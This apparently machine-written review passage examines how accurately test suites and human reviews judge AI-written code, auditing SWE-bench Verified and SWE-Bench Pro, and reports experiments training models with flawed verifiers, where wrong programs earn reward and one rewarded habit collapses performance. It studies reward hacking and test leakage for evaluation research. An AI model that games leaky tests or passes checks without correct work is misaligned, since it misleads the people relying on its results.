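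The averages weight four difficulty levels equally, which obscures a steep decline. For the 7B model, the precision of the CodeContests tests falls from 92.6% on the easiest problems to 10.8% on the hardest, where HARDTESTS reaches 55.9%. All recall figures at the hardest level are multiples of 5%, which suggests that they are based on about 20 correct programs. If so, CodeContests accepted all 20 along with about 165 wrong ones, and HARDTESTS accepted 19 along with about 15 wrong ones. Even with HARDTESTS, the best suite, nearly half of the accepted programs at this level were wrong.

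Two details of the method make the figures less certain. CodeContests has hardly any AtCoder problems, so the researchers recreated the CodeContests tests from the published description for more than half of the 1,253 problems. For Codeforces, they submitted half of the programs on problems where the three suites disagreed, but only 5% of those on problems where the suites agreed. At least one suite is wrong in every disagreement, so the figures overstate the suites' errors unless the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

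### How the stronger tests catch slow programs

HARDTESTS combines several kinds of test input and reports precision and recall as they are added. With ten small inputs written directly by GPT-4o, precision on the 7B model's programs was 42.4%. Adding random inputs, generated by short programs that GPT-4o also wrote, raised it to 64.7%, and adding inputs aimed at particular mistakes raised it to 79.2%. Recall dropped by only 0.6 points across the three steps.

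For the aimed inputs, GPT-4o first describes flawed solutions that a contestant might write, then describes a situation in which each would fail, and then writes code that produces that situation. One AtCoder problem gives a row of up to 100,000 squares, each with a height. A walker starts anywhere and moves right as long as the next square is no higher, and the program must find the longest walk. A 14B model's program tries every starting square and walks until it is blocked. Its answers are right, but on a row of 100,000 squares with steadily falling heights, it takes about 5 billion steps and runs out of time.

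Random heights don't reveal this, because a random row rises and falls so often that almost every walk ends after a step or two and the program finishes quickly. More random tests would hardly help. The program failed when the suite included a row of 100,000 falling heights.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored contest tests on a much larger scale in *CodeContests+*. They ran 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 CodeContests problems, each of which had at least ten correct and ten incorrect human submissions. For every problem, they calculated the share of correct programs accepted (recall) and the share of wrong programs rejected.

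On more than 4,000 of these problems, the original tests rejected nearly every program, accepting at most 10% of the correct ones and rejecting at least 90% of the wrong ones. An evaluation that used only wrong programs would have rated these suites among the best in the collection. A system that samples until a program passes such a suite would use up its whole sampling budget and return nothing, or return one of the rare programs that happen to match a faulty test.

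Wang and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. One is that many of the inputs break the rules of their task. Suppose the task is to order a set of jobs, some of which must come before others, and a valid order is guaranteed to exist. If an altered input makes job A wait for B and B wait for A, no valid order exists. Correct programs may then crash, print a partial list or do something else, so their outputs can differ from the stored one. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule-checking program for each problem and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated CodeContests inputs were valid.

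The other cause is tasks with several right answers. If jobs 1 and 2 must both come before job 3, "1 2 3" and "2 1 3" are both correct, but a suite that compares text with a stored answer accepts only one. Such tasks make up about a quarter of Codeforces problems, according to Wang and colleagues, and *HARDTESTGEN* found that 25.4% of its problems needed their own comparison function. One AtCoder task asks for T/X to within a thousandth, but TACO's tests reject a correct program that prints ten decimal places because its text differs from the stored answer.

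For their new version, CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had language-model agents write an input generator, a rule-checker and an output comparison for each problem. With an average of 25 tests per problem, about a quarter of the original number, the new suites reached 90% on both rates for over 80% more problems than the old ones, so the validity of the tests evidently mattered more than their number. With 98 tests, the new suites reached that level for almost twice as many problems.

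These recall figures are hard to reconcile with those in the table. If 40% of problems have a recall of at most 10%, the average over problems can't exceed 64%, yet *HARDTESTGEN* reports 86% recall for the CodeContests tests on human submissions. The selection of problems differs, since CodeContests draws on five contest sites and the human submissions in the table come only from Codeforces. The code that compares outputs may also be stricter in one study than in the other. Recall depends on both the tests and the program that runs them, so a team that copies a published suite into its own system should measure recall again there.

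### Tests written to break one program

Even the improved suites accept some wrong programs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected about 6,000 submissions on which the CodeContests+ tests and the official labels disagreed. They then had a language-model agent read a submission and search for an input that makes it fail. The idea comes from contests in which participants "hack" each other's solutions.

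An attack counts only if the input obeys the task's rules, the standard solution handles it correctly and the submission fails on it. Before attacking any submission, the agent attacks the judging tools. It sends the rule-checker an illegal input and an unusual legal one, and sends the output comparison a plausible wrong answer and an unusual right one. The agent repairs any tool that gives a wrong verdict. Fewer than 5% of cases needed a human expert, mostly on hard problems. The attacks on the judging tools are meant to find rules that a checker has overlooked, which Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to do for their own checker.

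Shi and colleagues report that the added tests reject more wrong programs and that accuracy on correct programs also improved. Experts examined a random sample of 600 attacks and found all of them valid, so probably fewer than about 0.5% of the whole set are invalid.

Some attacks find inputs that would almost never occur by accident. A program may compare long texts through a *hash*, a short number computed from each text, and treat two texts as equal if their numbers match. With a billion possible hash values, two random texts match once in a billion comparisons. But among about 37,000 random texts, there is a roughly even chance that some pair matches, and an attacker can search for such a pair and submit it. A contest counts a program that fails on this input as wrong. The same program may be adequate as an internal script but not in a public service that strangers can attack.

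This method needs both a standard solution and a program already known to be wrong. If it finds no errors in a new program, the program may be correct or the search may have been too weak.

### Extending a thin suite without a trusted solution

A system that selects among candidates usually has no trusted solution to supply the expected outputs for new test inputs. A model can write both the inputs and the expected outputs, but its mistakes then become part of the test. In the maximum-subarray task from the section on AutoPyVerifier, a model that wrongly allows an empty run will give 0 as the expected output for [-3, -1], and the test will reject correct programs and accept flawed ones.

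Comparing candidates with each other removes the need to write expected outputs for new test inputs. The system runs all candidates on these inputs, groups those that give the same outputs and picks from the largest group. This works if wrong programs fail in different ways, since correct ones necessarily agree. AlphaCode's grouping by behaviour and the method with lint scores in the previous section both use this idea.

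Choosing the most common output fails when many candidates share a mistake. Suppose 30 of 100 programs for finding the largest subarray sum are correct, 40 start their best sum at 0, and the other 30 have assorted bugs. On [-3, -1], the largest group wins the vote with 0, although the correct answer is -1. The new input separates the correct programs from that group, but the vote still picks the wrong answer. Disagreement proves that at least one group is wrong but doesn't show which, so a careful system could respond by asking for a human decision or a clearer task description.

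Adding candidates from a second model may not help, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's mathematics data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B both failed more than 95% of the time on 38 of the 128 problems.

Filtering tests with a single solution has a similar weakness. *HARDTESTGEN* describes an earlier method in which one model writes 20 complete tests, a stronger model writes a solution, and the system discards every test that the solution fails. This removes many invented expected outputs. But if the stronger model's solution starts its best sum at 0, the filter discards the correct test for [-3, -1] and keeps one that wrongly expects 0.

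*HARDTESTGEN* instead asks the model for a slow solution that tries every possibility, which is much easier to get right than a fast one. This solution computes the expected outputs for ten small, tricky inputs. An eleventh input has the largest permitted size, and a program passes it by producing any output within the time limit. On 165 AtCoder problems, this approach worked much better than the earlier method. It suits tasks where an exhaustive search is possible, as in many contest problems. For a function that renders a web page or updates a database, there may be no simple version to compare with.

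Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people. They expect that model-generated tests could widen the gap between weak and strong models, because a weak model would also write worse tests, but they did not check this.

### What passing a hidden suite certifies

A failure on a valid test proves that a program is wrong for that input, but a pass is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on where the inputs came from. If a program mishandles 1% of the inputs that a random generator produces, 98 independent tests from that generator will expose the error about 63% of the time. If a program passes all 98 tests, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3% of such inputs. These figures do not measure how the program handles inputs that the generator rarely or never produces, such as the long row of falling heights.

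The label also depends on the interpretation of the task built into the test suite. The program that returned "long." with its full stop is wrong according to MBPP+, but a user might well prefer its answer. Scoring a check against that label therefore partly measures whether the check matches the suite's interpretation.

Passing a test suite also doesn't show that a program has qualities the tests don't check. For example, a correct program can pass both the original and extended HumanEval tests while breaking every rule on naming, line length and comments. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow such rules and found that programs that passed only the original tests broke them more often than programs that also passed the extended ones. A style check could therefore provide a little information about correctness even after the tests have run, though it would also reject some correct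 programs.

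## Studies that compare automated checks with human judgement

Several groups have asked people to judge work that test suites also checked, to find out what the tests get wrong. Most of this research concerns repairs to real software. In SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software issues mentioned in the first section, an AI agent receives a project's code and a bug report and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Tests taken from the original human fix then accept or reject the patch. Reviewers have found that these tests accept some patches that no maintainer would want and reject some that work.

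### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Five AI models wrote the patches, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

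The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. The projects' automatic checks don't run on such old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favours the AI patches.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written a patch. Knowing the source can change a verdict. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 developers were less willing to accept an AI-generated refactoring that passed its tests than a human-written one, and only 21 were more willing. The question about AI code always came second, which may have exaggerated the difference. METR's blinding was imperfect, since AI code often has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a human patch from years ago.

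Maintainers also reject some good work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that 34% counts as 50%. Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores after this correction, and 34.9 points below without it.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and 23% would have been merged. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the correction. METR says in its summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

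The correction depends on a small sample. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the true baseline could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, and the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

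### Wrong behaviour and poor style

A maintainer may reject a patch that the tests correctly accepted. METR's form listed three main reasons for rejection: the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs, it breaks other code, or its quality is poor. The first two are false acceptances by the tests. The third covers code that may work perfectly but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, such as a patch that copies 30 lines instead of calling an existing function. That patch counts as correct when evaluating whether a check selects working code.

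The 42% of passing patches that remain unmerged after the correction therefore does not estimate the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches merged than its predecessor, but also more passing patches that failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had patches merged barely more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were due to quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. If a check were scored against merge decisions, its score would partly reflect such differences in style.

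Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every passing patch rated 80% or higher as a success, the uncorrected gap was still 23.8 points, so the need for small finishing touches explains only part of it.

METR cautions that the result doesn't compare people and models fairly or prove that the models couldn't do better, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. METR tested one benchmark with one agent setup, and much stronger models have appeared since. It also found that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only the leading model at each date.

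A merge isn't proof of correctness either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower on the main workload.

### Tests that demand an unstated name

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, though it hadn't picked the patches at random. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports far more wrong rejections, in a sample chosen very differently.

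OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every task that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 82 tasks (59.4%).

One of these tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. According to the bug report, it should read type hints, which are notes in a program that give the kind of value a variable holds. The original fix put part of this work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. The name does not appear in the bug report. If a patch reads type hints correctly but has no function of that name, Python stops with an import error before any test runs.

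In effect, the test file begins with a name check. Like the text search for `def maxSubArray(` in AutoPyVerifier, it can reject a working program because of a name. A careful generator can comply in AutoPyVerifier because the task states the name, but here the generator has no way to know which name is required.

OpenAI found that 35.5% of the audited tasks had "narrow" tests, which enforce implementation details that the description doesn't state. It doesn't report how many of these tasks had tests that require a particular name. A further 18.8% had "wide" tests, which check functions that the description never asks for. For instance, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three separate issues, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

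A test that requires a name the task doesn't state can also favour a patch from a model that has seen the answer over other working patches. To pass, a model must guess the name, infer it from the project or remember it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django 4.1 had introduced it.

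### Why the rate doesn't apply to all tasks

OpenAI audited the tasks that looked hard, and a test that rejects most correct patches makes its task look hard, so faulty tests are overrepresented in the sample. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the overall rate is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are faulty. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%.

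Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, show that the tasks no submission solves are far more likely to be flagged for overly strict tests. They had two language models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks in a benchmark, and flagged a task if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. In an initial trial on tasks that people had already labelled, this method flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests reviewers had called too strict and 4% of those considered fine. On the full benchmark it flagged 23% of tasks. It flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solve and 85% of those that none of them solve.

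Even an accurate rate of faulty tasks differs from the rate at which tests reject correct patches. A test may require one particular name and still accept nearly every correct patch, if nearly all of them use that name. To study this second rate, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 failed patches. In one Django task, a form field should show the attribute `maxlength="255"`. The original test requires the stored value to be the number 255, so it rejects patches that store the text "255". The loosened test instead checks the web page, which is the same in both cases.

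With the loosened tests, 1,331 patches (61%) passed. Some of these may be wrong, because looser tests accept more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a related case. They therefore call the gains an upper bound.

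Their figures also allow a rough estimate of recall. The original tests accepted 11,162 patches from the 30 submissions. If all of those and the 1,331 patches were correct, recall was about 89% over the whole benchmark and about 45% on the flagged tasks alone.

Two less selective counts concern missing information. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of the repair system Agentless inspected all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench. They found that 10.0% of the descriptions lacked information needed for a solution, such as a required name or an exact string. The other count comes from a newer benchmark meant to prevent this problem.

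### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) adds an interface section to its tasks, which lists new functions and classes so that a workable patch doesn't fail because it uses a name the tests don't expect. OpenAI recommended this benchmark when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

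An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks after reading the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review of these tasks, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In another, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher called 200 tasks broken, and the engineers called 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

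OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. Three of them make the tests reject correct code: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit requirements the tests enforce, and descriptions that are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description, in which the task asks for one space but the hidden test expects two. The fourth kind, tests that cover too little, leads to flawed code being accepted. The two reviews differed most on this kind, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents and researcher chose for 4.1%.

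Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks, and a final review covered the whole set. In 141 tasks (19% of the benchmark), the main fault was a test that required behaviour, names or files the instruction never stated, despite the interface section. In one case, the instruction told agents to use the folder's name when an application had no name. Two agents followed it and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

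Most repairs added the missing requirement to the instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the new text. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This tests recall directly, though on a small scale, because it runs the suite on a correct program whose author couldn't have copied the original's choices. Another 34 tasks had insufficient tests. One suite tested only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

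Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks, about two thirds of the benchmark. The share that gave wrong verdicts may be smaller, because in 223 of these tasks the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to stop a script from running the project's entire test suite. The engineers also rejected the automatic audits' complaints about 45 tasks, so people still need to check the problems a model flags.

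| Audit | Tasks judged | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | Engineers | 59.4% faulty |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | All 500 | Two language models | 23% too strict |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | All 731 | Two language models | 35% too strict |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 flagged of 731 | Agents and a researcher | 27.4% of 731 broken |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 flagged of 731 | Engineers | 34.1% of 731 broken |
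| Dan and colleagues, Pro | All 731 | Models, then engineers | 19% with unstated requirements |

The auditors disagree about which fault is most common. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. This is weaker evidence than the engineers' reviews. In one case, the tool flipt had a bug that made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied tests written while the bug existed, so a patch has to reproduce the bug to pass.

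### Both kinds of error in one audit

Datacurve tried to measure how often tests give the wrong verdict on a patch, which counting faulty tasks doesn't show. It compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge every patch. The SWE-Bench Pro tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve gives the Pro figures as 8% and 25% on its own site.

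These percentages could be shares of wrong and of correct patches, in which case the Pro tests have a false acceptance rate of 8.5% and a recall of 76%. They could also be shares of all patches. Suppose the tests accepted 50 patches in every 100. Then they accepted 41.5 correct patches and rejected 24, so recall would be 63%. They also accepted 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong patches, so the false acceptance rate would be 25%.

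This comparison treats a language model's opinion as the correct answer, and Datacurve has an interest in the result. *Veritas* gives reason to doubt that DeepSWE's tests are nearly free of wrong acceptances. Its audit removed one piece from the reference fix for each of 106 DeepSWE tasks. On 36 tasks, an incomplete fix of this kind still received full marks. Both results can be right, because a few of the missing pieces may have been unimportant and agents may rarely leave out those parts.

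### Rules scored against developers' grades

The audits above examine test suites that somebody else wrote, but earlier researchers studied whether a developer's own short rules agree with that developer's opinion of the outputs. SPADE, a system that Shreya Shankar and colleagues published in 2024, generates checks from a developer's edits to a prompt. If the developer adds "do not mention the price", an earlier output probably mentioned it, so SPADE has a language model write a check for mentions of the price. It then selects a small set of checks that aims to catch most of the bad outputs without rejecting too many good ones. On nine real applications, its sets wrongly rejected 21% fewer outputs than those of simpler methods.

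*Who Validates the Validators?*, a second 2024 paper by Shankar and colleagues, presents EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and several ways to check each one. The developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with the grades. It reports *coverage* (one minus the false acceptance rate) and the *false failure rate* (one minus recall).

Nine practitioners tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but seeing the outputs led them to add criteria or reinterpret old ones. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. As a result, the first and last grades in a session may follow different rules, and a check can be marked down for disagreeing with a standard that its author has since dropped. Code has a firmer standard than prose for judging whether a function returns the right number. Drift seems more likely to matter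 for questions such as the one METR asked maintainers.

### When reviewers disagree

Raw agreement between two reviewers can look high merely because most verdicts are the same. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer says yes, then

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *DiagEval* (2026), two test engineers decided whether AI-written applications met their requirements and agreed on 611 of 662 verdicts, or 92.3%. Because both passed about 82% of the cases, chance alone would produce 71.0% agreement, and kappa is 0.73.

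How much human raters agree depends heavily on what they are judging. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports an average kappa between human raters of 0.60 for program repairs, but only 0.26 for a set of generated code snippets. Researchers' own verdicts are imperfect too. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), 35 professional developers labelled 189 patches from older repair programs, and their labels matched about 89% of those the original researchers had assigned.

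If the two engineers in *DiagEval* made their mistakes independently, their 51 disagreements would correspond to an error rate of about 4% each. Label errors at that rate can seriously distort the score of a good check. The table shows how a perfect check would score if 5% of the correct candidates and 5% of the wrong ones were mislabelled.

| Truly correct | Labelled correct | Measured precision | Measured recall |
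|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 23 | 95% | 83% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 68 | 95% | 28% |

In the second row, 49 wrong programs are labelled "correct", and the check's measured recall falls each time it rejects one. On hard tasks, a low measured recall may therefore reflect labelling errors more than faults in the check. Having a third person settle disagreements, or running disputed cases again as *DiagEval* did, removes mistakes that only one reviewer made, but mistakes that both reviewers share stay in the data and don't lower kappa.

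The rule for combining verdicts also affects the results. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had three developers rate each of 1,699 tasks and used the most severe rating. This rule flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. If the developers had flagged tasks independently, each would have needed to flag only 27% to reach that total. OpenAI accepted discarding many good tasks because it wanted the remaining ones to be sound, but its later audit still found faulty tests among them.

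Other studies keep only the cases on which everyone agrees. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.93 for labels of test quality after its researchers dropped the tasks that the original annotators disagreed on. The remaining tasks are easier to judge than those a check will be used on. The two language models in Aggarwal and Hu's study had a kappa of 0.82 on tasks with clear human labels, but only 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified.

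## Experiments that train models on flawed checks

Mistakes in a check that only selects among finished programs affect which program a system submits. If a team trains a model on the check's verdicts, those mistakes can also change what the model writes.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several programs for a task, and training makes it more likely to write programs like those the verifier accepts. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, which compares each program with the others written for the same task. The *advantage* of a program determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

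A = (r − m) / d

Here r is the program's reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four of eight programs pass, those four each have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1. A wrong program that passes gets the same +1 as a correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

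Suppose a verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. A wrong program then earns reward 20% of the time and a correct one 80%, so training still favours correct code. A test suite, however, makes the same error every time it checks the same program. If no test contains a list of only negative numbers, the flawed subarray program from the section on AutoPyVerifier always passes, and training reinforces it as much as a correct program.

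### Two versions of training that differ only in the tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such recurring errors by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks in two ways. In one version, a program earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. The tasks, settings and amount of computation were the same in both versions.

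Each version ran five times with different random seeds, for 400 training steps per run. Zhang tested the trained models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks, always with the extra tests. Zhang also repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the measures and thresholds in writing before the relevant data existed. This prevents a researcher from choosing the measure that gives the most striking result. The other analyses are exploratory, so they deserve less confidence.

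### The preregistered results

After 400 steps, the pass rate on new tasks was only 0.20 percentage points higher for the Qwen models trained on the extra tests than for those trained on the original tests. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a small effect.

Training didn't improve the models much, however. Pass rates rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points on the whole. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, so the experiment rules out a large absolute loss but not the loss of a substantial share of the gain.

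Zhang also tested whether a small audit before training could predict on which tasks wrong programs would earn reward. The model wrote 16 programs for each task. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra tests was the task's audit score. Across 216 tasks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training, and 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks where the audit score was above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

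| Model | Rank correlation with the audit | Gap between flagged and other tasks | Confirmed bugs among wrongly rewarded programs (exploratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama 1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

An audit score of zero can be misleading on hard tasks. In each model family, programs that failed the extra tests later received more than half of the reward on one task with a zero score. At most four of the 16 audit programs for those tasks had passed the original tests, too few to reveal much.

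Zhang ran 800-step experiments with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds each, to test whether 400 steps were too few for the problem to grow. Neither family met the preregistered criterion, which was a rise in the share of groups in which every accepted program was wrong. The Llama result is weak evidence because the Llama test would miss a rise of about four percentage points roughly 63% of the time.

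### What the wrong rewards paid for

The remaining findings are exploratory. The Qwen models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on the extra tests (roughly 59% against 50%). This advantage almost disappeared on new tasks, which a team watching only the training reward would miss.

In the runs with the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. They made up 8.8% of all programs written in those runs and about 15% of the rewarded ones. (One passage in the paper gives 8.82% as the share of rewarded programs, but the reported pass rates fit only a share of all programs.)

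Some of the extra tests are faulty, and two attempts to validate the labels on small samples had failed, so Zhang classified all 2,821 programs under written rules that a person approved. This confirmed that 47.57% of the programs had real bugs, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed for reasons such as invalid inputs, unstated conventions, time limits or tests that rejected correct code. Earlier versions of the rules had given 68.84% and then 59.91%, before the reviewer recognised more faults in the tests. The average share of real bugs is 81% if every task counts equally, so a few tasks with many disputed programs lower the overall figure.

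Rewarding these bugs doesn't seem to have taught the models to write more of them. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled programs from the models before training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' programs.

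The advantage formula partly explains this. When correct and wrong programs in a group both pass, they have the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. But in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, all the accepted programs failed the extra tests, so training could encourage only programs that failed them.

The signs of harm on particular tasks are inconsistent. Training on the extra tests gave Qwen a lead of 1.60 points on the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests the audit had flagged, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. Five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and the DeepSeek models showed a gap of 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

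### Random flips

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses how verifier noise affects learning. If the verifier's errors are random, the average rewards of correct and wrong programs differ by Youden's index, which is recall minus the false acceptance rate. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, the theory predicts that learning slows as this difference shrinks, stops when it reaches zero and reverses when it is negative.

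Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. With probability p, they reversed every test result for all 16 programs in a group, and they redrew the errors each time a task came up. A full reversal changes the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 70% of it at p = 0.15.

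Error rates up to 15% caused little measured harm. The best score at 15% was 89.2%, compared with 90.0% without errors. In the revised analysis, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the error-free runs at every tested rate up to 20% and was about 2 points lower at 30%. Larger losses remain possible because there were only 90 validation tasks and a few seeds. At 20%, the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

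The pattern of errors matters even when the errors are random. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual programs at a rate of 10%, the best score fell to 86.4%, a larger drop than when they reversed the results of whole groups at a rate of 20%. Reversing individual results changes which programs in a group look best.

More training doesn't always make up for random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that in experiments on grade-school mathematics with 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models, the accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more compute. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Qwen2.5-7B tolerated flips on 40% of questions but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

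### Errors that reward a habit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a verifier recurring errors. They trained models for 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact check available for comparison. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct after training.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
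| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a different word | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without a certain formatting mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |

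Accepting near misses stopped progress early. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned reward, so most advantages were zero. A parsing check used as the only reward would probably have the same problem, because almost every program from a current model parses.

The two words had such different effects because they tended to appear in different kinds of answers. Answers with the first word usually still worked through the sum, so rewarding it left much of the model's ability intact. The second word tended to appear in answers that used a method that usually gave the wrong result, and training reinforced that habit until the model almost never solved a problem. When the verifier accepted this word only half the time, the models didn't learn the habit and training went nearly as well as with a correct verifier.

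An error rate measured before training would not have predicted these results. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the near-miss rule so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo.

### Why the three results can agree

The likely explanation is that the three kinds of error differ in what a model can gain by changing its behaviour. Random flips don't consistently reward any kind of program. In Egashira and colleagues' worst cases, a single habit earned reward on every problem. The errors in Zhang's tests recur, but each rewards particular wrong programs on one task, and learning to write them earns no reward on the next task.

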